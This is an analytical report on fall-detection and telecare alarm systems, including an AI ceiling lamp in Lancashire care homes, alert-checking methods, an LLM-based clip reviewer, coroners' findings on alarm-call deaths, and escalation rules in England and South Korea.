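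But the lamp counted the falls in both periods, and its software was still adjusting to the room during learning mode. If it later mistook fewer ordinary movements for falls, the count would drop even if residents fell just as often. The count would also drop if staff "snoozed" the lamp more while they were in the room once alerts reached their phones. Early Wi-Fi problems may have caused the opposite error by hiding some falls in learning mode.

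Learning mode also always came first, and there was no comparison group. Managers chose residents at high risk, some presumably during a bad spell of illness or after a change in medication. People chosen at such a time tend to improve later whatever anyone does, and comparing residents with themselves does not remove this effect, which is called regression to the mean.

The lamp may nevertheless have prevented some falls. In one home, staff learned from it that a woman with unexplained bruises was regularly falling at night and getting herself back to bed. They turned on the night light and fitted a grab rail, and she fell much less often. In Kendal, images showed a man repeatedly tripping over a suitcase he had taken out of his wardrobe and forgotten about, so his family took it away. These examples show plausible ways to prevent falls, but not how much of the 32% was real.

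The Kendal home also provided its own incident records, which do not depend on the lamps' count. Capstick and colleagues compared 21 rooms with lamps and 80 without, for three months before and after installation. In rooms with lamps, staff recorded about 0.63 falls per resident per month before installation and 0.66 afterwards. In the other rooms, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.55. (The evaluation labels these as daily rates, but the home's total of 117 falls in the first three months is consistent only with monthly rates.) Capstick and colleagues interpret the smaller rise as a sign that the lamps helped. They may be right, especially since staff would have learned of more of the falls in rooms with lamps. But recorded falls in those rooms did not decrease, so the apparent benefit depends entirely on the increase in the other rooms.

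Before installation, staff in Kendal recorded about a third as many falls per high-risk resident as the lamps counted across the whole programme. Staff may have missed most falls, as they did in the Tokyo care home, or the lamps may have counted many events that were not falls. An earlier study of the same lamp in seven Suffolk homes found that recorded falls went up, and its author attributed the increase to better detection. A change in recorded falls is therefore weak evidence that residents are falling more or less often, unless the home uses the same reliable method to count falls before and after installation.

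### Ambulance call-outs

The ambulance figures are better evidence because neither Nobi nor the care homes produced them, and because they include comparison homes. Capstick and colleagues compared the change in call-outs at 57 homes with lamps against the change at 371 homes without them. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as the larger size of the homes with lamps, and of any trend that affected both.

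Regression to the mean remains a problem. The commissioners chose homes that had recently made many emergency calls for falls, so some were probably at a temporary peak. The researchers noticed an apparent effect just before the lamps went live, and suggest that staff were already benefiting from the preparations. Homes coming down from a peak would show the same early drop.

The size of the drop in call-outs is also hard to explain by fewer falls alone. Capstick and colleagues find it reassuring that falls dropped by 32% and call-outs by 23%, but the fall figure covers only rooms with lamps, about a fifth of each home, while the call-out figure covers every room and every kind of emergency. For fewer falls in the rooms with lamps to explain the whole drop in call-outs, those falls would have had to cause about 70% of the home's call-outs beforehand.

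The lamp could also have reduced call-outs for falls that nobody saw. Some homes used to call an ambulance whenever a resident on blood thinners had such a fall, in case of a head injury. With the lamp, staff could look at the images and decide that the resident had not hit their head. This might save many unnecessary trips, but the evaluation did not follow up residents for whom staff decided against calling, so it cannot show whether staff missed any injuries.

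The statistical evidence is borderline. If the lamps had no effect, a difference in total call-outs at least this large would occur by chance about 5.3% of the time, just over the usual 5% threshold. For call-outs ending in a trip to hospital, the figure is 4.0%. The researchers write that the results "do not allow us to definitively conclude" that the lamps reduce call-outs, though they consider it very likely. In Kendal, call-outs rose from one in the three months before installation to seven in the three months after. The researchers suspect winter illness caused the rise, and the numbers are too small to show an effect either way.

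The savings estimates depend on this uncertain result. Each lamp cost £751 a year for the first three years. In the two scenarios the researchers consider most realistic, a home with about ten lamps would save the NHS £8,601 or £26,096 a year after the cost of the lamps. The lower figure assumes that the 40% of residents admitted after a trip to hospital stay for a day or two, and the higher figure assumes they stay for 12 days. Neither figure includes Wi-Fi upgrades like the one in Kendal, which cost almost as much as an average home's ten lamps do in a year.

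### No count of false alarms or missed falls

The main evaluation report gives no figures for false alarms or missed falls, only comments from staff. Some said that the lamp gave alerts for cleaners and other staff, or when residents moved an arm or leg over the side of the bed. Others said that it sometimes missed a fall, which the report suggests could be due to unstable Wi-Fi. Most staff were positive, and 84.3% found it easy to respond to the alerts, so the lamps probably did not overwhelm them the way the Australian system overwhelmed staff. But the programme had access to every alert and could have asked staff to mark each one as real or false.

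The absence matters because others have made strong claims about the lamp's accuracy. A case study published by TSA, the UK trade body for telecare, says the lamp detects "100% of falls" with no false negatives. The case study is based on a pilot that began with eight bedrooms. The comments from Lancashire staff contradict the claim but can't show how often the lamp missed a fall.

Commissioners have also begun to rely on the lamp instead of staff. In a separate project, six residents had their one-to-one care at night reduced, saving £467,296 a year. There is no count of missed falls, so nobody knows how much protection these residents lost. Elsewhere, a home tried leaving a resident without one-to-one care, and the resident wandered out of the bedroom, beyond the lamp's view, and fell. However, 89.4% of managers reported no reduction in one-to-one monitoring.

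Although NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026) calls the evaluation independent, the NHS team that ran the programme collected much of the data and co-wrote the report with researchers from Lancaster University. Nobi supplied the records of falls and response times. The university researchers did their own analysis and state many of its weaknesses, but they could not check falls that the lamp had failed to record. Some of this caution is missing from the report's summary, which calls the ambulance results statistically significant without separating the total from the hospital trips. It is also missing from a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Services*, which cites reductions in falls and long lies of 37% to 49% from technologies such as this lamp, all above the Lancashire estimate for falls.

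### Four technologies in Cornwall

A smaller English pilot had a less favourable result. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes seven care homes that each tried one of four systems during 2024. Two other homes joined but did not complete the installation. The evaluators compared ambulance records from April 2021 onward for the seven homes with those for the rest of the county's 183 homes.

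Falls and ambulance call-outs were already decreasing across Cornwall, and the pilot homes followed the same trend. The ambulance service had also begun to resolve more calls by telephone, which reduced call-outs whether or not a home had sensors. The evaluators concluded that any direct effect of the technology was "at best modest". Without the county's records for comparison, the pilot would have looked like a clear success.

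Homes that used a particular ceiling-mounted system had very few falls while it was in use, and their staff valued its alerts. Other homes struggled with sensors that reacted to televisions and radios or were hard to place in old buildings with creaky floors. Staff lost trust in systems that gave false alarms and missed falls. As in South Australia, the surroundings caused many of the errors, so a test in another building would not have predicted them.

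Seven homes with four systems are too few to rule out a reduction as large as the one reported in Lancashire. Cornwall Council acknowledges this, and adds that the evaluation started after installation and usually gathered views from only one staff member per home. It recommends longer data collection, a trial of only one or two systems, and compulsory checks of each building beforehand.

### Going live safely

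A home should first run the system silently to measure its accuracy as well as check its connection. Someone needs to record whether each alert the system would have sent was real, by checking the saved images or asking whoever was in the room. Staff should keep up their normal checks and record every fall they find, to show which ones the system missed. With ten lamps and the fall rate in Lancashire, 36 days of learning mode would include about 22 falls per home. Three homes would reach the 60 or so falls needed for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity, provided that someone also checked for falls that neither the lamps nor the staff had noticed.

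The evidence for a silent period comes mainly from what happened when staff received alerts from software that was not ready. Lancashire's experience shows that a silent period is practical in dozens of homes, but no study has compared homes that began silently with similar homes that did not. South Australia's four months of calibration show that a preparatory phase is not enough by itself. The home must also decide beforehand what result would be good enough to go live.

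Before the system goes live, the home also needs to set a limit on alerts per shift, based on how much time staff can spare. Suppose two carers work at night, checking an alert takes four minutes, and the manager thinks they can spare 40 minutes between them without neglecting other residents. The limit is then ten alerts a night. It should cover every system in the building, including call bells and bed-exit warnings, since the same two carers must answer them all. If silent running produces 25 alerts a night, the home should fix the causes, monitor fewer rooms or choose another system. Raising the alert threshold just to meet the limit would make the system miss more falls.

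No evidence shows that ten, or any other number, is the right limit. The Australian staff could not keep up with an average of five or six alerts per site per shift, but nearly all of those were false, and staff might cope with more if a larger share were real. The Lancashire evaluation did not count alerts, so it does not provide a second data point.

Each shift should have a named person who responds to alerts, and a second who takes over if the first is busy. Otherwise, everyone who receives an alert may assume that someone else is going. The large drop in response times in Lancashire supports sending alerts directly to nearby staff, but the evaluation did not test whether naming one of them as the responder makes a difference. It also cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the monthly review of slow responses. A monthly review can identify a home with a persistent problem,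 but it happens too late to help a person who waits six hours on the floor.

Finally, the home and the supplier should agree in advance when they would switch off live alerts. The South Australian pilot had an expected limit of ten false alarms a day, but ran for its full 12 months with more than three times as many. The home and the supplier could agree to return the system to silent running if false alarms exceed the limit on, say, three shifts in a week. Staff would continue their normal checks in the meantime, which is a good reason not to cut those checks when the system first goes live.

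A stopping rule based on missed falls can work after only a few falls. Suppose a home stops live alerts if the system misses at least four of the first six falls that staff find. If falls are independent of one another, a system that detects 80% of falls would fail this test less than 2% of the time. One that detects 22%, as the Australian system did at its best, would fail about seven times in eight, and one that detects 2% would almost certainly fail. Neither the South Australian nor the Lancashire evaluation tested a stopping rule, so the case for one rests on this arithmetic and on the Australian pilot's year of unheeded warnings.

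## Checking an alert before sending help

Since most alerts are false, a service has to decide whether to send someone every time or check first. The check can be a cancel button on the device, a voice call, an image, a second sensor, a call to a neighbour or software. Any of these checks can result in a real emergency being dismissed, and most add delay.

Services still check alerts because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. The illustrative service with 1,000 wearers gets 800 real alerts and 18,250 false ones a year. If a check removes 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real alerts, the service would send help to about 910 false alarms a year instead of 18,250, but it would also dismiss 40 real alerts.

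| | No check | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real emergencies visited | 800 | 760 |
| Needless visits | 18,250 | About 913 |
| Visits a day | 52 | 4.6 |
| Visits that find an emergency | 4% | 45% |
| Share of all falls that lead to a visit | 80% | 76% |

At 45 minutes a visit, the two responders on duty would together spend about three and a half hours a day on visits instead of 39, so they would nearly always be free when a real emergency came in. However, 40 people a year would set off an alert in a real emergency and get no visit. The service would avoid about 433 needless visits for each of these missed emergencies, so the check is clearly worthwhile if the service regards a missed emergency as 99 times as bad as a needless visit.

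However, the 5% is an average. A check that consists of asking people whether they are all right fails much more often for some than for others.

### How many alerts end as accidental

The usual check is a voice call from an operator. At Lifeline, the call ends if the person says they are fine, and the operator arranges help if there is no reply.

Operators can answer alarm calls quickly. *Looking back* (2021), by the British alarm company Taking Care, reports an average of 6.2 seconds, apparently for calls answered in 2020. But an average doesn't show how long the slowest calls took. In a case described in *Derek Burt* (Taylor, 2026), a coroner's report, an alarm call took five minutes and 49 seconds to reach an operator at Appello while the caller's husband was bleeding heavily.

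Three studies show how staff classified the alerts they received. *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) covers people in and around Berlin who were given motion sensors and a pendant that detected falls. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* (Janovský, Maška and Hána, 2024) analyses two years of alarms from 216 Czech clients. *Healthcare utilization in older patients using personal emergency response systems* covers about 2,600 American patients. *1.1 million alarm calls answered in 2023* (2024) gives Taking Care's own figures for that year.

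| Service | Alerts | Tests and technical messages | Accidental | Needed help or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin | 1,897 | 26% | 50% | 1% |
| Czech Republic | 4,409 | 12% | 55% | 17% |
| United States | 78,585 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Taking Care, UK | Over 1.1 million | Not reported | Not reported | About 5% |

The American service looks different mainly because its devices sent so many test signals. Staff in all three studies recorded between 62% and 68% of alerts as accidental when tests and technical messages are excluded.

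In Berlin, 684 of the 951 accidental alerts came from the automatic trigger rather than the button. Among alerts that staff coded as either accidental or an emergency, about 8% of the manual ones were emergencies, compared with about 4% of the automatic ones. A button press is therefore stronger evidence of an emergency than an automatic alert, and an operator should need more reassurance before closing a manual alert.

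These figures record what staff concluded, which may differ from what happened. If an operator wrongly closes a call as accidental, the call is counted as a false alarm.

### The death of Mr YZ

Mr YZ, as the coroner called him, was 64 and lived in sheltered accommodation in Berkshire. He had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Godfrey (2025), in *Mr YZ*, reports that the disease had slurred his speech, altered his response to pain, slowed his thinking and reduced his insight into his condition. He also tended to neglect himself.

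In the early hours of 2 March 2024, Mr YZ broke and dislocated his right ankle, and the bone came through the skin. At 02:20 he pulled his emergency cord, which connected him to Appello. His first words were unintelligible. The operator asked questions, and he indicated that he was all right and did not need help. The operator ended the brief call and logged it as accidental. He died of blood loss sometime before 08:00.

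Godfrey found that the operator had missed a chance to get him life-saving help, and that the lack of prompt treatment had contributed to his death. The operator might have learned more by giving him more time, asking him to repeat his first words, or asking open questions or more specific closed ones. But the operator was trained and had followed both Appello's protocol and the Telecare Services Association (TSA) guidelines, which most of the industry uses. Godfrey warned that people with other conditions, such as dementia, faced the same risk.

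She addressed her report only to TSA, so Appello had no duty to reply. TSA's *Response from The Telecare Services Association* (2025) describes the changes Appello made. Before the death, Appello's script had one open question, "what's your emergency", and one closed question, asking whether the person was OK. The two answers were meant to give the operator enough information to close the call. The new script adds a second open question, about the reason for the call, and the instruction "Call cannot be closed without fully confirming the Service User's welfare." Appello has trained all its operators in the new process and is working with a Huntington's disease charity.

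TSA also had its auditors listen to the recording. The operator had asked one open question and two closed ones, and Mr YZ's faint answers to the closed ones indicated that he needed no help. Appello's records showed that he had Huntington's disease, but this did not prompt the operator to ask more. TSA promised to review its standards on questioning, its compulsory training and the tool that helps operators choose questions, but gave no dates.

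TSA emphasises the operator's lack of questioning and knowledge of Huntington's disease, but Godfrey found that the operator had followed the guidelines. If she is right, better training in the old guidelines would not have saved Mr YZ.

The new script may not be enough either. Its two open questions are nearly the same, and someone whose speech is hard to understand may be unable to answer either. The rule about confirming welfare is the more important change, but TSA's letter does not define confirmation. If "I'm OK" counts as confirmation, an operator could still close a call like Mr YZ's. The letter reports no test of the new script.

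### When "I'm OK" is weak evidence

A person's answer is useful only if they can hear the question, understand it, judge their condition and reply clearly. Dementia can interfere with all of these except hearing. Homecare staff interviewed for *Safety for older adults using telecare* said that some people with dementia do not understand where the alarm's voice is coming from. *Carer and clinician perceptions of the use of emergency medical services* describes a woman who calls 999 when she feels unwell but does not always remember why by the time the crew arrives. Shock from blood loss may also confuse someone who has never been confused before. A person with poor hearing may say yes to a question they did not catch.

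Under the cost rule, a visit is worthwhile if an alert has at least a 1% chance of being real. In the illustrative service, an alert that the check dismisses has about a 0.23% chance. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 wearers have dementia or a similar condition, and that they say they are fine in half of their real emergencies. They account for 80 real alerts and 1,825 false ones a year, and the check dismisses 40 of the real alerts and about 1,734 of the false ones. A dismissed alert from this group has a 2.3% chance of being real, so the service should visit even after a reassuring answer. This would add about five visits a day, far fewer than if the service visited after every alert.

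The 50% figure is only an illustration, because these sources do not measure how often people in real emergencies say they are all right. It is important that a person's condition changes what the operator must do. An on-screen note about Huntington's disease did not help Mr YZ, because the protocol still allowed the operator to close his call.

### Letting the wearer cancel

A cancel period lets the wearer stop a false alarm before it reaches anyone else. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues tested this for watches designed to detect cardiac arrest in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (2026). Twenty-five people wore a watch that gave 10 to 19 alarms at unpredictable times during one afternoon and evening, and tapped the screen as quickly as they could after each alarm.

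| Type of alarm | Cancelled within 10 seconds | Cancelled within 20 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vibration, with or without sound | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Sound only | 89.4% | 95.5% |

A detector that gives 511 false alarms per wearer a year would pass on about nine of them if it had a vibrating alarm and gave the wearer ten seconds to cancel. If wearers of fall detectors cancelled as reliably, the example service's false alarms would drop from 18,250 to about 310.

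Older people would probably not respond to alarms as quickly in everyday use as they did in the test. The older group averaged only about 60 years old, everyone knew that alarms were coming, and the fastest people won a bonus. The researchers did not test alarms at night. They also cite a Google study with 31 false alarms, in which wearers cancelled 90% within 15 seconds and 97% within 35 seconds.

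Wearers can also miss the prompt. Highways News' *VESOS highlights emergency false alarm identification solutions* reports that smart watches at a British music festival made more than 700 emergency calls after misclassifying energetic dancing as car crashes.

A longer cancel period does more harm in some emergencies than in others. In cardiac arrest, Hup and colleagues estimate that each extra ten seconds reduces the chance of survival by about 1%. After a fall, the usual danger is a long time spent on the floor (a "long lie"), so the roughly 90 seconds Apple allows add little risk.

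Hup and colleagues tested only false alarms, so their results do not show how often an injured person would cancel a real one. Someone who has tapped "I'm OK" after every false alarm for months may do it by habit after a real fall. The risk increases if designers lower the alarm threshold and rely on the wearer to cancel the extra alarms. In tests on *SisFall*, a 2017 dataset of staged falls and everyday movements, a threshold low enough to catch almost every fall also triggered false alarms on up to seven in ten everyday movements. The dataset's developers concluded that wearers would be pressing the cancel button regularly.

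### Asking someone else, or looking

Staff can call a relative or neighbour instead of relying on the person's own answer. In Berlin, a contact person cleared 12 of the 55 alerts that staff had coded as emergencies. In the British trial in *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, when someone did not press a daily "OK" button, staff phoned the person first, then their contact. They called the emergency services if they could reach neither and believed the risk was critical.

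Neither study reports how long the calls to contacts took or how many real emergencies the contacts dismissed. A neighbour who visits can see an injury that the person does not mention. A daughter who spoke to her mother at lunchtime cannot know whether her mother has fallen since. The operator should therefore ask when the contact last saw or heard the person, and close the alert only if that was after the alert went off.

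A camera can make checking an alert faster. In *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions*, carers who had cameras with two-way sound said a check took them seconds, though others found cameras too invasive. But the image may not show that someone needs help. The person may be behind a bed, or sitting upright with an injury that a low-resolution or heat-sensing camera cannot show.

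A second sensor adds little or no delay when both sensors record the same moment. Lifeline's button uses an accelerometer and a pressure sensor because slamming a door can disturb the first and bending down can disturb the second. But a system that requires both sensors to agree misses more real falls. If each sensor detects 90% of falls and they fail independently, both will detect the same fall only 81% of the time. Letting a second sensor raise an alert's urgency is safer than letting it cancel the alert. Movement in the hall ten minutes after a suspected fall might mean the person has got up, but it might also be a partner, or the person crawling towards the phone.

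### Software that reviews the alert

Software can review an alert before help is sent. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) tested a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for reviewing short clips from a heat-sensing camera. A simple trigger picks out moments with sudden sound or movement, and the model classifies each clip as a fall or not. If it detects a fall, the system asks the person whether they are all right. Junca and Junca work for Senecta, which is developing the system.

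In 76 hours of ordinary life in one occupied room, the model reviewed 395 clips and classified none as a fall. Two conventional detectors flagged 45 and 76 of the same clips. But the model also ruled out five of the nine staged falls visible on camera.

Most of these misses came from one sentence in the model's written instructions, which said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. The developers had added it because staged falls behind a bed were hard to judge. The model applied it to people lying along the edge of the picture, often while describing their collapse. Without that sentence, the model caught all nine visible falls and 13 of 15 that ended out of sight. It gave no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips, but it mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls. An instruction like this therefore works as an alarm threshold, because loosening it catches more falls but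 can also cause more false alarms.

The model also caught more falls when it had sound. Under an earlier set of instructions, it caught ten of the 15 hidden falls with sound and five without it. Reviewing a clip from the room took a median of 21 seconds, but one in ten reviews took more than 74 seconds, and for part of the study the service took minutes to respond or did not respond at all. A system that waits for the model's result needs a time limit, after which it treats the alert as real.

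Other software questions the person. Developers have worked on this for years, as *Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems* shows. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, put such a check into a four-legged robot. It looks and listens for four signs and adds up their weights to get a risk score:

- a sudden drop of the body (0.55)
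- a phrase such as "I cannot get up" (0.50)
- lying down for at least five seconds (0.35)
- closed eyes for at least five seconds (0.25)

Any one of these signs makes the robot ask, "Are you okay?" It then waits 60 seconds for an answer, or 40 if the score is at least 0.70, or 20 if it is at least 0.90. New signs can shorten the wait but never extend it. For example, a drop alone starts a 60-second wait. If the robot detects ten seconds later that the person is lying down, the score rises to 0.90 and the deadline moves to 30 seconds after the first question. If nobody answers in time, the robot sounds an alarm and sends alerts.

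The robot's check handles silence well, but a single "okay" ends it. To avoid repeating the question, the robot then ignores that the person is still lying down or has their eyes closed, until they move or open their eyes. Someone who mumbled "okay" and then lost consciousness on the floor might therefore never set off another check. Meng and colleagues ran 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones, all with one researcher. The trials confirmed that the rules and timings worked as designed, but did not show that they suit older people in an emergency.

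A score like the robot's can also rank alerts so that operators answer the most urgent first. Ranking alerts is safer than dismissing them because somebody still deals with every alert, provided that the lowest-ranked alerts have a maximum waiting time.

### Safer rules for closing an alert

The case for stricter rules comes mainly from individual deaths and from companies' own procedures, not from trials that compare one rule with another.

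Operators should ask questions that the person cannot answer by habit. For example, "What were you doing when you pulled the cord?" requires more than a yes or no. If the answer is unclear, the operator should ask the person to repeat it and then ask specific questions, such as whether they are bleeding or can stand up. Godfrey's findings support this approach, but Appello's version of it has no published results.

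**Silence or a confused answer should leave an alert unresolved.** Many services send help when nobody answers, but fewer have an equally clear rule for an answer that makes no sense. Careline365 (2026) describes one such call in its reply to a coroner about the death of Jean Groves, who had dementia and learning difficulties. Groves pressed her pendant at 04:53. The operator could hear that she was distressed but could not tell what had happened and, unlike Mr YZ's operator, called 999 a minute later because an injury was possible. A community response service later declined the case, partly because nobody could confirm an injury. Every service that handles an alert therefore needs to follow the same rule, or one may decline a case because of the same uncertainty that led another to act.

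Notes about the person should change the procedure for checking an alert. For someone with dementia or slurred speech, the record should state that "I'm OK" is not enough to close an alert, and should name a second check to use. This should be a different kind of check, because asking the same question again adds little when whatever made the first answer unreliable probably affects the second.

In the illustrative service, calling people back after they dismiss an alert is worthwhile, because a dismissed alert has a 0.23% chance of being real, well above the 0.05% threshold for a phone call. The service would make about 48 of these calls a day, which would take less than an hour in total if each lasted a minute, though some people would resent a second call at night. If the person doesn't answer, the service should send someone to visit. A call back might have saved Mr YZ if he had stopped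 answering by then, but he might also have said again that he was fine.

Derek Burt's death shows that a service can have the equipment to call back and still fail to use it. His bedbound wife raised the alarm with a wristband. The ambulance service apparently tried to phone her 15 times, but the phone was in another room. Taylor found that Appello could have called her through the unit in her bedroom, but nobody did. Her husband had stopped breathing when she pressed the wristband again, 37 minutes after the first alarm.

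A centre could test these rules cheaply with staged calls. Actors would pull a cord, mumble, and then say they were fine, and operators would not know which calls were staged. Comparing the old and new scripts would show how many of these calls operators close under each. The centre should also include accidental calls, because a script that never let operators close a call would pass the test on mumbled calls but overwhelm responders with false alarms.

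## Deciding whom to send, and when

Once an alert has passed the service's check, someone has to go to the person. The choice of responder matters because a responder who arrives and cannot deal with the emergency has to call another, who only then sets out.

| Responder | Reason to send them | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative or neighbour | Often the nearest, and may have a key | May be asleep, away or unable to lift the person |
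| Mobile responder from the telecare service | Has experience of helping people up after falls | One or two may cover a whole town |
| Care staff | Know the person, and in a care home are minutes away | Have to leave other people |
| Ambulance crew | Can treat injuries and illness | May take a long time if the person seems uninjured |
| Fire service | Can fight a fire and force a door | Leaves less cover for other fires |
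| Police | Can check a home where nobody answers | Can give only limited medical help |

For a fall without an obvious injury, a relative or mobile responder is usually a sensible first choice. A service also needs to know in advance which cases each responder will accept, to avoid a refusal like the one in Jean Groves's case.

### Setting escalation times

An escalation time should follow from how soon the person needs help:

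latest time to call the next responder = time by which help must arrive − the next responder's journey time

Suppose a service wants somebody with every fallen person within 60 minutes of the alert, and its mobile responders need up to 40 minutes to get there. If it rings a relative first and the relative hasn't arrived, it must call a mobile responder within 20 minutes of the alert. A cancel period and a voice check may take four of those minutes, which leaves 16. Ringing three relatives in turn for five minutes each would take 15.

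The formula should use a slow journey time, such as the time within which nine out of ten journeys finish, because help would often come late if it used the average. The clock should also keep running until someone reports that they are with the person. A son who promises to set off may get stuck in traffic, and nobody will notice if his promise has already closed the alert.

In a fire, there may be no time to try one responder before calling another. If smoke could kill the person within five minutes and the crew needs eight to arrive, the crew may already be too late, and waiting to call adds to the delay. The service should call the crew at once, keep checking the alert while the crew travels, and call the crew off if the alert proves false. A crew that turns back after two minutes loses about four minutes, much less than a full visit would take.

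### Korea's national service

South Korea's national service for older people living alone and for disabled people combines direct dispatch with a separate check. *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* (2026), the official guidelines, makes the service available to anyone aged 65 or over who lives alone, whatever their income. Each home has a gateway with a speaker and buttons, which relays signals from the sensors. The newest version also comes with a wearable device. The signals follow different routes. The national number for fire and ambulance services is 119.

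| Signal | First step | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency button or smoke detector | The gateway plays a cancel message for about 15 seconds, then reports to 119 | A local worker also gets the alert and phones the person |
| Fall detected by the wearable | The devices offer 15 seconds to cancel, then call for help | As above |
| Heart rate of 40 beats a minute or less | The gateway asks whether the person needs 119 | The person presses the emergency button if they do |
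| No activity for a locally set period of up to six hours | The person appears on a worker's list | The worker phones, then asks neighbours or others to check, or visits, and calls 119 or the police if an emergency seems likely |

If the person doesn't respond after a detected fall, a call for help goes out. After a low heart rate reading, the instructions tell the person to press a button for help, which someone who has fainted cannot do. The two routes differ because some healthy people and some people on heart medicines have slow pulses, and automatically reporting each one could cause many false alarms. A safer compromise would be for a worker to phone when nobody answers the gateway's question.

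From 18:00 to 09:00, and all day on holidays, a central monitoring centre responds first. Its staff phone the person by at least two of three routes: mobile, landline and gateway. If the person reports harm, the centre phones 119 to confirm that a crew is going, and calls the person back within one to two hours. The local worker completes the case on the next working day, and goes out at night only for exceptions such as a real fire or an alarm that keeps malfunctioning.

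The gateway has already reported to 119, so a slow check by the centre need not delay the crew. The summary of the centre's night procedure covers people who say they are safe and people who report harm, but it has no step for someone who answers none of the calls. The guidelines include such a step only for the newest devices, where an automated call checks on the person and a local worker takes over if the call fails. The summary also has no step for telling 119 that an alert was false, so the centre could close a case while a crew was still on its way.

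The chapter on the workers' duties sets no time limit in minutes for the first phone call, a visit or a handover to 119. Workers must act first and report afterwards, but the firm deadline is for entering the outcome of each emergency, which they must do by the tenth of the following month. A supervisor could therefore check whether a worker filed the result on time, but would have no standard for how quickly the worker should have responded.

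For inactivity, the timing of the checks can matter more than the limit. Workers must check the list at least twice each weekday, after they arrive and before they leave. If they check at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., the local limit is six hours, and someone collapses at 12:30 p.m., the limit passes at 6:30 p.m. and nobody phones until the next morning, more than 20 hours after the collapse. If the collapse is on a Friday, the wait could last until Monday, more than 68 hours. The central centre checks inactivity once a day at weekends and on holidays, but only for people whom local workers have put on a priority list, which can include at most 20% of users.

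Shortening the limit to one hour would not solve this, because someone who collapsed at 5:30 p.m. would still wait until 9 a.m. The gateways from 2020 to 2022 also contain a radar that counts a person as active if it detects breathing or a heartbeat. This prevents false alarms during naps, but it could keep an unconscious person off the list as long as they are breathing in front of the radar.

Seongnam, a city south of Seoul, had 836 dispatches and interventions for the service's 5,863 users between January and September 2025, or about three a day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seongnam City Earns 'A Grade' in Emergency Safety Reassurance Service*. The 119 emergency service arranged hospital transfers in 574 cases, and the fire service responded to fire detections in the other 262.

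These figures leave out any ambulance crew that arrived and found nothing wrong. The 262 fire detections work out to about one for every 17 homes each year, which would be a high rate if all were real fires. Steam may have caused some of them, since the guidelines warn that rice cookers and electric kettles can set off the smoke detector. Workers and the central centre have to classify alerts as real emergencies, mistakes, oversensitive detectors or faults. Korea could therefore publish the share of false alerts for each type of signal, but Seongnam's announcement does not give it.

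Seongnam also had to work without the automatic route in September 2025, when a fire at a government facility shut down the service's computer network. The city made an automated call to its users every day and then checked on all 5,863 by phone or in person. It has 16 emergency workers, so each would have had about 366 people to check. A service that relies on direct dispatch should decide beforehand who would check on users during an outage and whom they would check first.

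### A pendant call from a burning house

Bernard and Caroline Cleall, a couple in their seventies, died in a fire at their home in Croydon, south London, on 5 January 2022. Caroline Cleall had limited mobility, and the council had given her a pendant alarm after a hospital stay. The inquests ended in April 2025, and Collett's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner's report from May 2025, describes what happened after she pressed the pendant.

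1. The pendant worked and connected her to an operator.
2. She could not communicate meaningfully, because she could not leave the sitting room, where the fire was, and the main speaker unit was elsewhere. Smoke had incapacitated her husband.
3. A smoke alarm was sounding in the sitting room, but the operator did not hear it.
4. The operator sent the telecare service's mobile responders.
5. The responders arrived, found the fire and called the fire brigade. By then it was too late to save the couple.

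Sending responders first makes sense when an unclear call is probably about a fall. Here, it meant that the fire brigade set out only after the responders had arrived. If the responders took 20 minutes to get there, for example, the operator's choice would have delayed the fire brigade by 20 minutes.

The Clealls' smoke alarm could warn only people within earshot. A linked smoke detector also sends an urgent signal to the alarm receiving centre, without anyone pressing a button. It would have alerted the operator to a probable fire, possibly before Caroline Cleall reached for her pendant. The London fire service told the inquest that telecare services should recommend linked detectors by default. NFCC calls the lack of linked smoke detection the primary risk to life in telecare fire deaths.

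Linked detectors can send their signals to an operator instead of calling the fire brigade directly. In the arrangement NFCC recommends, the operator filters the signals and passes emergencies on within a fixed time. This protects a resident only if there is a limit on how long the operator can wait for an answer. For a smoke signal, a service could allow one short call and, if nobody answers, treat the signal as a fire.

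Another coroner, Fiona Wilcox, addressed the operator's role after the death of Elizabeth Griffin. The *7 Minute Briefing* from the Hereford and Worcester fire service (HWFRS) lists her recommendations. She recommended that operators learn what a smoke alarm sounds like in the background of a call, and that services record which clients have no linked detector and take this into account in life-threatening situations.

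Training operators to recognise the sound is cheap, but it might not have helped the Clealls, because the alarm was in a different room from the speaker unit. The record of who lacks a linked detector may be more useful. Suppose one unclear call in 2,000 comes from a home on fire, and linked detectors catch 90% of fires. If a home's working linked detector has not gone off, the chance of a fire drops to about one in 20,000. If the service regards a missed fire as 10,000 times as bad as a needless fire engine trip, the cost rule puts the threshold for sending one at about one in 10,000. On these invented numbers, the operator should send the fire service alongside the usual responders when an unclear call comes from a home without a linked detector, but not when it comes from a home whose detector has stayed silent.

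Collett's formal concerns were about the choice of equipment, not the order of dispatch. Caroline Cleall had the basic telecare package, which did not include a linked detector. Council staff could not see the hospital assessment behind that decision because it was on an NHS system. There was no evidence that anyone had discussed the better package with her, and the staff due to review her care four to six weeks later apparently lacked the same information. An operator can respond only to signals from the equipment someone chose to install, so a dispatch rule needs to start with the assessment of the home.

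### Responders who cannot get in

Derrick Tully, who was 61, had vascular dementia and had fallen repeatedly. His temporary flat in London had no key safe, a small locked box outside a home that holds a key. Lee's March 2025 coroner's report, *Derrick Tully*, explains that Tully had a pendant alarm and two carer visits a day, but that neither carers nor emergency services could get in if he did not answer. His family, his carers and other professionals had repeatedly raised the problem.

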